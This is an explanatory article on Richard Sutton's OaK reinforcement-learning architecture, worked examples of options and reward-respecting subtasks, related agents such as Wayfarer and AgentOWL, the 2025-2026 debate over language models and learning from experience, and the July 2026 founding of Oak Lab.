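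The first is the average reward the agent collects if it starts option o in situation s, where K is the number of steps until the option stops. The second is the probability of stopping in each situation s′, multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step taken. With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops at the doorway after ten steps has p = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for the doorway instead of 1. Because p accounts for delay, a planner can compare long and short options directly.

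### Planning with two options

To plan, the agent updates the value of a situation using the best option available there:

V(s) ← maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Suppose the robot is in a workshop and, as before, loses one point a minute until it reaches its charger, with γ = 1. Its first option is to drive to the hall, which takes three minutes and always works. The hall has a value of −6, so this option is worth −3 − 6 = −9. Its second option is to take the lift, which takes two minutes. Four times in five the robot gets out in the lobby, which has a value of −5. Otherwise it gets out on the wrong floor, which has a value of −20. The lift is therefore worth −2 + 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−20) = −10. The robot sets the value of the workshop to −9 and prefers to drive.

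Then a delivery blocks the way out of the hall, and the value of the hall falls to −14. Driving is now worth −17 and taking the lift is still worth −10, so the robot can switch to the lift without first driving to the hall and getting stuck. The planner needs only one prediction for each option, however long the option lasts.

The example assumes that the robot already has two useful options. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the designers supplied the options in the 1999 experiments. In OaK, the agent is meant to find its own.

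### One robot through the five steps

The abstract of Sutton's lecture at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) describes a cycle of five steps: create a feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve it, learn a model of the solution, and plan with the model. *The Oak Architecture*, from NeurIPS, calls this the FC-STOMP progression, for Feature Construction, SubTask, Option, Model and Planning. An agent would run all five steps at once, for many features.

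**Feature construction.** Suppose the robot combines some of its existing features into a new one that equals 1 next to the building's back door and 0 elsewhere. The door is usually locked, but on some days it is open and is a shortcut to the charger.

**Subtask.** The robot now sets itself the problem of reaching the back door. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to pose such a problem. They assume that the agent estimates the value of a situation as a weighted sum of its features, w·x(s). For feature i, the value of stopping in situation s is then

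zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

where wᵢ is the current weight on the feature and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that weight takes. The agent looks for the option that maximizes the average of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹zᵢ(S_K)

Suppose two features, "grey floor" and "back door", both equal 1 at the back door. The grey floor has a weight of −8, and the back door has a weight of −2 while it is locked, so the estimated value is −10. On days when the door is open, the back door's weight rises to +3. The subtask uses this higher weight even while the door is locked, so stopping there counts as −5 instead of −10, a bonus of 5. The robot therefore practises getting to the door before it opens and has the skill ready when it does.

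The subtask is "reward-respecting" because the ordinary rewards still count along the way. If the robot lost ten points for driving through wet paint, it would learn a route around the paint. Most earlier methods ignored the main reward. For example, they would have taught the robot the shortest route, even if it went through the paint. A feature whose weight never changes doesn't need a subtask, since the robot can learn its value once and never has to plan with it again.

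**Option.** The robot learns the policy with temporal-difference learning. It stops wherever stopping is worth at least as much as carrying on. It can also learn about the option while doing something else, so one trip can train many options. If the option would turn left with probability 0.8 and the robot's current behaviour does so with probability 0.4, a left turn gets double weight when the robot updates the option.

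**Model.** The robot uses the same kind of learning to predict how much reward the option brings and what its features will be, on average, when the option ends.

**Planning.** One morning the robot finds the back door open, and the weight on that feature rises. The planner combines the new value with the option's model to calculate how the change affects the value of being in the workshop or the rooms around it, so the robot doesn't have to drive from each of them to find out.

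The results are supposed to guide the next round of feature construction. In Sutton's design, the agent records how useful each feature, option and model has been, ranks the features, and sets subtasks only for those near the top. If planning often picks the back-door option, the back-door feature rises in the ranking and is used to build new features. The agent could combine it with a green light on the lock to form a feature for "back door open", which would get its own subtask. Repeated rounds would produce increasingly abstract features.

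Sutton and colleagues described this feedback in 2022 as a future extension but gave no rule for it. A rule would have to give new features time before judging them, because a feature can't prove useful in planning until the agent has learned an option for it and a model of that option. Continual backprop protects new units for a similar reason, but learning an option, modeling it and planning with it takes much longer than a single unit needs to gain influence.

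### The experiments with two and four rooms

The evidence for reward-respecting subtasks comes from very small simulated worlds. The first has two rooms, totalling 72 cells, joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in one room and earns +1 for reaching a goal in the other. It loses a point for every step it takes in a grey area between the start and the hallway. The best route goes around the grey area and has a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

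The researchers gave the agent one feature per cell and chose reaching the hallway as the subtask. The agent wandered at random and learned an option that reached the hallway while avoiding the grey area, as intended. It then learned models of the option and of the agent's four ordinary movements over 50,000 steps, though 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning.

Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single movements. An option that took the shortest path, straight through the grey area, made planning slower than having no option, because the planner had to consider it in every cell even though it was rarely part of a good route. With a bonus weight of 100 instead of 1, even the reward-respecting subtask produced the shortest path, because the bonus outweighed the penalties.

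The second world had four rooms and four hallways, and the agent went where it intended only two thirds of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Eigenoptions and option-critic, two established methods for discovering options automatically, came next. Eigenoptions follow the main directions in which the places in a world connect, while option-critic starts with random options and adjusts them to increase the main reward. Planning with single movements was slower at first but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than any of the others, though Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be meaningful.

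These experiments test the subtask formula but not the discovery of abstractions. People chose the hallways and set the bonus weight, while the agent's own weights were still zero. The steps also ran one after the other, with no deep network.

### Systems that contain parts of OaK

Two systems from 2026 go much further, each with a different part of the cycle missing.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that discovers options from the pictures on the screen as it plays Atari games. Machado also worked on the 2022 subtasks. One of Wayfarer's networks learns features that change slowly, such as one that separates two regions of a game joined only by a narrow passage. A second network learns two options for each feature, one that increases it and one that decreases it. A third network chooses among these options and ordinary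 actions to get a high score. The options take the agent to new places, and the pictures from those places improve the features.

Slow change alone would be a poor guide, because a countdown timer also changes slowly and the agent can't influence it. The first network therefore also learns to identify, from two pictures, which action the agent took. This pushes it towards features the agent can control.

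Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games where progress had been unusually slow. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, its median result was 0.69 after 200 million frames. It beat two strong agents that don't use options and matched DreamerV3, an agent with a learned world model. In a shorter comparison, Wayfarer's median score was 2.5 times that of a version without options. In the detective game Private Eye, one option learned to reach a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to get when choosing one action at a time. In Montezuma's Revenge, options from the first room avoided deadly skulls in rooms the agent had never entered. But Wayfarer, like other agents of its type, never got a positive score in Pitfall.

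Wayfarer relies on replay and has no world model, and planning with its options is future work. Its options resemble eigenoptions and ignore the game's reward. This makes sense for exploration, because a reward-respecting subtask has no reward to take into account until the agent finds some.

AgentOWL learns option models and plans with them. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) gave it a list of goals for three Atari games and a simulated robot arm, such as touching a certain object or stacking two blocks. Its model predicts which goals will be met when an option ends. The agent practises inside this model, which takes little computation because each imagined step covers a whole option. It then uses what it learned to decide what to try in the real game.

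AgentOWL mastered more skills than the systems it was compared with, where mastery meant success in at least half of the last 100 attempts. In one test, the blocks started in an arrangement it hadn't trained on. It combined two known skills and succeeded in all 100 attempts, while an agent without options succeeded in 73 percent. However, people chose the goals, usually ordered them by difficulty, and described each scene to the agent as a list of objects. A language model also suggested which earlier skills might help with a new goal and wrote parts of the world model as short programs.

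In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) ask which features a subtask should include. They object that the 2022 method assumes a supply of ready-made features and gives each one an option. Their agent waits until it reaches an unusually novel situation, then works out which parts of the situation made it novel. The new subtask is to recreate only those parts. A robot that has just grasped a cup for the first time would practise grasping cups and ignore where everything else on the table was. In three tasks with rare rewards, the method beat agents without options and an agent that tried to recreate the whole situation. However, recreating what was novel isn't always useful. For example, seeing a new poster in the corridor again doesn't help a robot reach its charger.

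### Which components work

In his 2025 talk, Sutton sorted the parts of OaK into four groups. Some seemed done, and others would be done if continual deep learning and the learning of step sizes worked. There were many ideas for a third group but no specific proposal. The rest seemed easy but had to wait for the others. For some parts in the table, his view is inferred from the 2022 experiments and the MIT lecture.

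| Part of OaK | Sutton's account | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning of values and policies | Not yet reliable in deep networks | Streaming methods and continual backprop work in small networks |
| A step size for each weight | Solutions are taking shape | Algorithms exist, including SwiftTD |
| Feature construction | Unsolved | Wayfarer learns a fixed number of features from pictures |
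| Choice of features for subtasks | Rank them by usefulness, once the other parts work | Choice by novelty works in three tasks; ranking by usefulness in planning is untested |
| Subtasks | A formula exists | It works in gridworlds with hand-picked features |
| Options | Standard algorithms, if continual deep learning works | Wayfarer learns them from pictures, with replay |
| Option models | Standard algorithms, on the same condition | They work in gridworlds, and in AgentOWL with lists of objects |
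| Planning | Works in gridworlds, but the choice of what to plan about is open | AgentOWL plans towards goals that people supply |
| Removal of useless parts | Has to wait for the other parts | No test in a complete agent |

Nobody has demonstrated the whole design. According to The Tech, Sutton told his MIT audience that he couldn't show large-scale examples mainly because continual learning wasn't reliable. A small demonstration should be easier. In the gridworlds, learning with one weight per cell was already reliable, and Sutton and colleagues thought running their four steps at the same time looked straightforward. Feature construction is probably the bigger obstacle at small scale.

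### The number of options

Every option makes planning take more computation. In the two-room world, one extra option raised the number of predictions per update from four to five. A thousand extra options would raise it to 1,004, and most of those options would be irrelevant in any given room.

The models also take up a lot of memory. With d features, the linear model from 2022 needs about d² weights for each option, so an agent with one option per feature needs about d³. At 10,000 features, the models alone would have a trillion weights, as many as the whole agent Oak Lab wants to build. OaK will need smaller models, such as ones that share weights or leave most of them out.

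One reply is that subtasks for single features multiply far more slowly than subtasks for whole situations. Twenty features that are either on or off give 20 subtasks but more than a million possible situations. Options also become more useful as tasks get harder. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four discovered options gave no benefit in a task with two rooms. With five rooms, the agent without options struggled, and only one set of discovered options earned a positive return on average.

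OaK is supposed to limit the number of options by removing the least useful ones. The largest collections of options so far don't test this. AgentOWL assumes fewer than 100 goals, and its training takes more computation with each added goal.

### Errors in the models

An option model that predicts average features can describe situations that don't exist. For the lift, it would predict that the robot ends up 80 percent in the lobby and 20 percent on the wrong floor. This is harmless if the agent's values are weighted sums of features, because the value of the average features then equals the average value of the possible outcomes, −8 in this case. If a deep network computes the values, the two can differ. Sutton and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the values as weighted sums and having the agent learn better features.

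A harder problem is that an option's model goes out of date whenever the option changes, and in OaK, features, options, models and values all change at once. Suppose the robot shortens its route to the back door from six minutes to four. Until it relearns the model, it still plans on six minutes, so it may rank the option too low and discard it.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues handled this in AgentOWL by ignoring training attempts with options that had not yet settled. AgentOWL also gradually stops relying on its model for each skill, which an agent that plans throughout its life can't do. Lintunen and Machado call the constant change in options one of the biggest problems they faced. In Wayfarer, the main network learns from the individual actions taken during an option, so a useful behaviour can survive even if the option that produced it changes.

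The 2022 planning method assumes that the models are normally accurate and stable while the values still change. This seems to conflict with the big world hypothesis, under which all knowledge needs constant revision. Both can be true if some things change much faster than others. The layout of a building may stay the same for years while the best route changes every day. OaK depends on this being true of many parts of the world, because planning with an outdated model can make the agent's behaviour worse.

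### Does OaK build in too much?

Several researchers discussed the design on the podcast TalkRL minutes after the talk in Edmonton. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned at length against built-in structure and then proposed so much of it. He and Alex Goldie thought that an agent with memory, trained on a great many tasks, would learn to plan by itself if planning helped. Goldie said that most breakthroughs of the past ten years had come from removing structure.

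OaK prescribes how an agent builds abstractions, but the agent learns the abstractions themselves from experience, so nobody has to tell the robot about back doors. The same could be said of temporal-difference learning, which is also a built-in procedure. According to another participant, Sutton had told the audience that he didn't mind people building things in as long as they weren't proud of it.

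Beck himself pointed out a drawback of his alternative, which is that learning how to learn from many tasks moves more of the work into a phase before release. He saw this as a tension in Sutton's position, since OaK also learns how to learn. But OaK's step sizes are meant to adapt during the agent's single, continuous life, so they don't require such a phase. The objection to five fixed steps is stronger. No experiment has compared OaK with a general network that has the same experience and computing power, and none can until somebody builds a complete OaK agent.

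### MuZero, Dreamer and the claim of "no instances"

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said there were "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model" in the field. He accepted that AlphaGo planned, but its designers had given it the rules of Go.

The claim is wrong as he worded it. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned its own model for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and used it to search ahead. DreamerV3 learns from experience simulated by a learned model. In the 2022 paper, Sutton and his co-authors defined planning as using a model to improve a policy or value function, and DreamerV3 does this. Their own agent in the two-room world also learned a model and planned with it.

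Javed immediately narrowed the claim to "self-discovered abstractions". He said that other researchers build models of the next second or millisecond, whereas people think in more abstract terms. The narrower claim excludes more systems. MuZero and Dreamer discover their own internal descriptions of situations, but they predict one step at a time. AgentOWL predicts the results of whole options, but people chose its goals. Wayfarer discovers its options but doesn't plan.

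The four-room experiment is a small exception. Its eigenoptions and option-critic options came from automatic discovery methods, and the researchers learned models of both and planned with them. But nobody has shown an agent that discovers its own features and options, learns models of them and plans with those models while every part continues to learn.

It is also unclear how much such an agent would gain over one that predicts step by step. Wayfarer matched DreamerV3 without a world model, learning from a single copy of each game while DreamerV3 collected experience from several in parallel. Options can therefore make up for the lack of a model, at least in those ten games. Lintunen and Machado have left for later work the question of whether planning with the same options would add much.

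## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over language models, imitation and discovery

Sutton wants agents to discover their own abstractions instead of taking them from people. The leading AI companies start from language models, which first learn from what people have written. Both sides appeal to the essay "The Bitter Lesson".

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its two readings

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that the most effective methods in AI are general ones that can use ever more computation. Chess researchers had spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton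 concluded that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but later stops helping and even holds back progress. Computation keeps getting cheaper, which favours search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation increases.

Researchers who build language models cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of their approach, because their models improve predictably with computing power. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay had become almost a biblical text for them. They ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning it will benefit from extra computation. But Sutton also warns in the essay against relying on human knowledge, which makes up nearly all of a language model's training text.

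Sutton accepts both readings. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are a positive example of the lesson because they made enormous scaling possible, and a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. The scaling has already happened, but the limit is a forecast, and citing the essay can't settle whether it will come true. In 2025 Sutton described the lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that might not hold for the next 70.

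### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the forecast in more detail. It divides recent AI into an era of simulation and an era of human data, to be followed by an era of experience. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero found new strategies for chess and Go, but only in simulators with a clear reward. Language models then handled a much wider range of tasks, but without the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to combine that range with the ability to discover.

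Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone probably can't take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same over long streams of experience, in which they would act and observe through more than conversation. The agents' rewards would come from measured consequences, and they would plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

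Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The essay is more favorable to language models than Sutton's later statements. Silver and Sutton thought existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, whereas Sutton left Keen because he thinks AI needs fundamentally new ideas. Silver and Sutton also counted adaptation within a model's context as a form of learning from experience. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia brought up in-context learning a year later, Sutton replied that the weights never change. Silver co-wrote the essay, which may explain some of the difference.

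### The case against language models

In September 2025 Sutton made a more hostile case against language models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. For example, a robot that has read thousands of descriptions of how people walk to the charging room can produce another one. By contrast, a robot with a world model predicts that turning left will bring it to the doorway, checks whether it does, and corrects the model if it doesn't.

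Patel replied that a language model will predict a user's next message if asked. Sutton said this wasn't a prediction in the sense that mattered, because the model wouldn't change if the user wrote something else. This objection depends on the model's weights being frozen, so it wouldn't apply to a model that kept learning.

His other objection was that language models have no goal, and he considers having one the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive, so it isn't a goal about the world. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one answer better than another. He therefore rejected the common view that training on text gives a model a useful prior, a starting point that later experience can improve.

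Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton accepted that such a model could have a goal, which was to find the proof. But he said mathematics was "more like standard planning", because a program can compute the consequences of each step, while an agent has to learn how the physical world responds.

That concession weakens his argument about priors. If reinforcement learning supplies a goal, earlier training can help a model reach it, even though that training had no such goal. A robot that has learned to recognize doors from photographs will probably find its charger sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, calls Sutton's position "a form of essentialism", in which language models can never do something because they lack a supposedly necessary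 property, even when people see them doing it. It also grants that an agent with continual learning might be a better design.

### School, muscles and the word "Paris"

Sutton also told Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". Infants wave their hands and move their eyes, he said, and nobody gives them examples of the right movements. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people in the Arctic can't work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so they have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to prediction and trial-and-error learning. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

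Huang objected in the Sequoia interview that all of school is supervised learning. Sutton replied that squirrels don't go to school, and that even pupils don't receive the kind of examples supervised learning needs. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil hears only a sound and has to find the muscle movements that produce it. Javed added that he would make a different sound if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does.

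In this strict sense they are right, because a brain's outputs are commands to muscles and nobody can supply the correct ones. Karpathy agrees that although animals watch demonstrations, nobody moves their limbs to train them. The closest case he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to show how to use a spoon.

But the argument has little bearing on language models. A model produces text, so the written word "Paris" is the output it has to learn. The argument applies better to robots, because a video of a person opening a door contains no motor commands. Engineers can record the right commands, though, by steering the robot remotely.

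It also leaves open how much people learn from each other by other means. Alfred Lin, the other Sequoia interviewer, said school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could have. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture too, as part of their experience.

### What animals and children copy

Songbirds show how imitation and trial and error can work together. A young white-crowned sparrow memorizes an adult's song and practises it later. In 1965 the biologist Masakazu Konishi reported that birds deafened between these two stages never sang the song properly. The bird remembers the song, but it has to hear its own attempts to learn which movements produce it. This supports Sutton's point about muscles and contradicts the claim that imitation has no basic role in animal learning.

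The evidence that newborns imitate adults is weaker than people once thought. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found no sign of imitation. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when the adult did something else.

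Older children copy readily, sometimes more than they need to. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had a person show young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to open a puzzle box, including some useless steps. When a transparent box made the useless steps obvious, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children still copied them. Copying every step wastes effort on a simple box, but it makes sense for Henrich's seal hunters, who may not know which step keeps the meat from poisoning them.

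The evidence therefore supports Sutton's view of muscle movements and probably of the first weeks of life. But children later learn in a way that squirrels apparently don't, and this kind of learning matters for the skills that AI companies most want, such as science and engineering.

### Fossil fuels and ghosts

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but in Patel's view people could not have got from water wheels to solar panels without it. He made the same point with Go. AlphaZero played better than AlphaGo without starting from human games as AlphaGo had, but AlphaGo was already superhuman and used much less computation.

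Patel also claimed that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. The mathematics partly supports him. Let y* be the token that actually comes next and π(y*) the probability the model gives it. Supervised learning moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y*)

A reinforcement learner would instead choose a token according to its own probabilities and receive a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. Its average movement is

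π(y*) ∇ log π(y*)

Learning from rewards moves the model in the same direction as imitation, but the step is smaller by the factor π(y*). If a new model assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens, it learns 50,000 times more slowly from rewards, because it has to guess the correct token before it gets a reward, while imitation provides that token every time.

On longer tasks, an agent may almost never reach a reward. Karpathy recalled in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he once worked at OpenAI on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked at random and almost never earned a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which already contain knowledge of web pages. This is practical evidence for using language models as a prior, which Sutton rejected.

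Karpathy doubts that animals show how to do without pretraining. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote. He calls the results of training on human documents "ghosts", imperfect copies of people that developers may gradually make more like animals. He conceded to Sutton that people shape these systems at every stage, and that nobody has an algorithm that could be put into the world and learn from experience alone.

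Patel challenged the comparison with evolution when he interviewed Karpathy. He said DNA is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on mainly a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, which is closer to what Sutton wants to build. Karpathy replied that training on text also develops general abilities, such as learning from context, in addition to teaching the model facts. He suspects that the facts partly hold the model back, and would like to remove many of them and keep the abilities, a position not far from Sutton's.

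Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms. When a model works through tens of thousands of tokens and then learns only whether it succeeded, it gains at most one bit of information. Animals learn from everything they sense along the way, as Sutton's agent would by updating its world model. Patel suggested that a language model might learn to start its own supervised training whenever it came across something worth remembering, though he didn't know how well this would work. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

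### The June 2026 speech on discovery

Sutton narrowed his claim in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this fits generative AI, by which he means systems that learn from examples to produce similar text, images or video. In his view, their output is good when it follows the examples and novel when random choices lead away from them, but never both.

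He did not deny that such systems are useful, or that AI can make discoveries. He denied that supervised learning alone can make them. Discovery, he said, needs three steps:

1. variation, which produces different possibilities
2. evaluation, which finds out which of them work
3. selective retention, which keeps the best

Sutton credited earlier thinkers with this idea, including the psychologist Donald Campbell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Evolution, science, reinforcement learning and search all work this way. A generative model varies its output by choosing it partly at random. But according to Sutton, supervised learning leaves the model unable to evaluate that output as it runs, so it loses a good new idea as easily as a bad one. A user who asks for ten pictures and picks the best supplies the missing evaluation. To make discoveries without such help, a system needs a clear objective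 of its own, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

The variation doesn't have to be completely random. Sutton said that a good scientist doesn't pick theories by chance, but would have nothing to discover if they already knew the answer.

The claim that output is never both novel and good is too strong. A network that has learned to add can, without any random choice, correctly sum two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. Sutton's own list of systems capable of discovery includes AlphaFold, which learned mainly by supervised learning from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and then predicted the structures of many other proteins. AlphaFold also learned from examples to estimate how reliable each part of its prediction is, so supervised learning can provide at least a rough form of evaluation.

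Sutton's argument is stronger where the examples don't settle the answer, because when several explanations fit what is already known, something has to test them. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* interprets his criticism as covering only models that don't evaluate their own output, and notes that a language model with search, reinforcement learning or a proof checker can be part of a system that makes discoveries. Sutton made the same exception, and named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as one of the systems that qualify.

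### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. Unless the model was right on its first attempt, someone or something had already separated this proof from failed attempts before the mathematicians checked it.

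By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the rule (x − y², y) undoes it. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of this kind can undo the original. The counterexample disproves this for three or more dimensions.

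To verify such a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and checks that two different points end up in the same place, which means no rule could recover the original points. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. The hard part was therefore proposing a good candidate, not evaluating it. In Sutton's terms, the variation must have been well informed, and the obvious source is the model's knowledge of human mathematics.

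The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

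The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Lean can't tell whether the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant, and *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) noted that experts would still have to examine that. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted the code, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed it as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

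Proof checking was therefore indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis, since no referee could have read the whole argument. Search, directed by Alpöge, also played a part. Karpathy wrote in 2025 that the leading laboratories used reinforcement learning pervasively after training on text, and Patel credited this combination with the olympiad medals. But the companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much reinforcement learning contributed to any of these three results.

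### Do the results refute Sutton?

These results don't refute the claim in Sutton's speech, because each passed a clear test and the models behind them were almost certainly trained with more than supervised learning. He had already made this exception in 2025, when he told Patel that a model could have a goal in mathematics.

However, the claim is now so narrow that it rules out little. If a model trained only on text proposed a million proofs and a checker found one that was valid and new, Sutton would credit the discovery to the model and the checker together. By his definition, no system with a checker can be a counterexample to his claim. If Karpathy is right about how widely leading companies use reinforcement learning, the claim is also about a kind of model that they no longer sell on its own.

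The results do count against what Sutton told Patel about priors. A prior matters because it affects how well a model guesses. With a perfect checker and 5,000 independent attempts, a model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts has a 99 percent chance of success, while one that finds it once in a billion has a chance of about one in 200,000. Models that began with human text made major discoveries in 2026, and no system that learned mathematics from experience alone is known to have matched them. Such a system may still overtake them, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo and as "The Bitter Lesson" would predict.

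Results in mathematics also can't show whether the same approach would work where nobody knows the rules. A robot has to find out what its actions do, and a chemist has to wait for the experiment. Evaluation in these settings is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so a system can't make millions of bad guesses. This favours language models because good prior knowledge becomes more valuable, but it also favours Sutton's approach because learning as much as possible from each result becomes more important.

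People also chose all three problems, two of which had been famous for generations before any AI worked on them. An OaK agent would have to pose its own problems and judge which were worth solving, which neither Lean nor a panel of mathematicians can do for it.

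## July 2026: Sutton and Javed leave Keen and found Oak Lab

By the summer of 2026, Sutton and Javed wanted to build an OaK agent at their own company. They announced the company, Oak Lab, on Monday 13 July. *7/13*, a newsletter mtslive published the same day, called it a "neolab", the industry's word for a young company that does AI research before it has much to sell.

Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in a post on X. He wrote that he and Javed had "broken away to start our own startup" and would follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", The Next Web reported. He added that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and thinks that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience", meaning what an agent goes through while it is in use.

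The disagreement he described is about deep learning, whose current methods he called "weak and inefficient". In the longest version of the passage, quoted by The Decoder, he said they need new ideas and "a thorough reworking" before they can support AI's more ambitious goals. This is consistent with a path that is only "slightly" different if "slightly" refers to the companies' aims, which are close, and "thorough" refers to the methods.

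BetaKit, The Next Web and The Decoder all quoted Sutton on the launch, but none quoted Carmack, so their account of the split is one-sided. The only reason they give for the departure is the two men's differing views on deep learning.

### How far apart the two companies were

Carmack's slides from 2025 support Sutton's description of the common ground. He wrote that "LLMs can know everything without learning anything" and called for learning from experience instead of from "an IID blender" (Keen Technologies). IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which describes examples drawn at random from one unchanging source. Developers shuffle a language model's training text to get close to this, but a robot's stream of camera images is far from it.

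The slides also describe Keen's work as "research, not product" and say that key, fundamental discoveries remain to be made. So Keen, like Sutton, thought that important ideas were missing, but Sutton's post more specifically suggests looking for them in the way networks learn.

Oak Lab's website describes algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit, while Keen's Atari robot relied on replay, which mixes stored data into training. But Javed was the first author of the paper on that robot, so the use of replay doesn't clearly divide those who left Keen from those who stayed. Sutton also didn't mention replay in the passages that the three outlets quoted, so there is no good reason to treat it as the cause of the split.

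It is still unclear whether deep learning needs more than tweaks. Sutton has good grounds for calling the standard methods weak, since ordinary networks lost their ability to learn in one experiment after another in his research. But the remedies that worked were fairly modest. Continual backprop and the streaming agents of 2024 both kept most of the standard method, and someone at Keen could reasonably have read those results as a case for more tweaks. Sutton would presumably reply that these successes came in small networks, and that no tweak has yet given an agent a reliable way to build its own features.

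### Location, money and staff

The Decoder places Oak Lab in Toronto, which is the best available answer but depends on that single report. BetaKit covered the launch as part of its reporting on the Prairies but gave no location. Sutton was living and working in Edmonton when he joined Keen, according to Amii, but this is weak evidence of where Oak Lab is, because Keen was Carmack's firm in Dallas and Sutton worked for it from Alberta.

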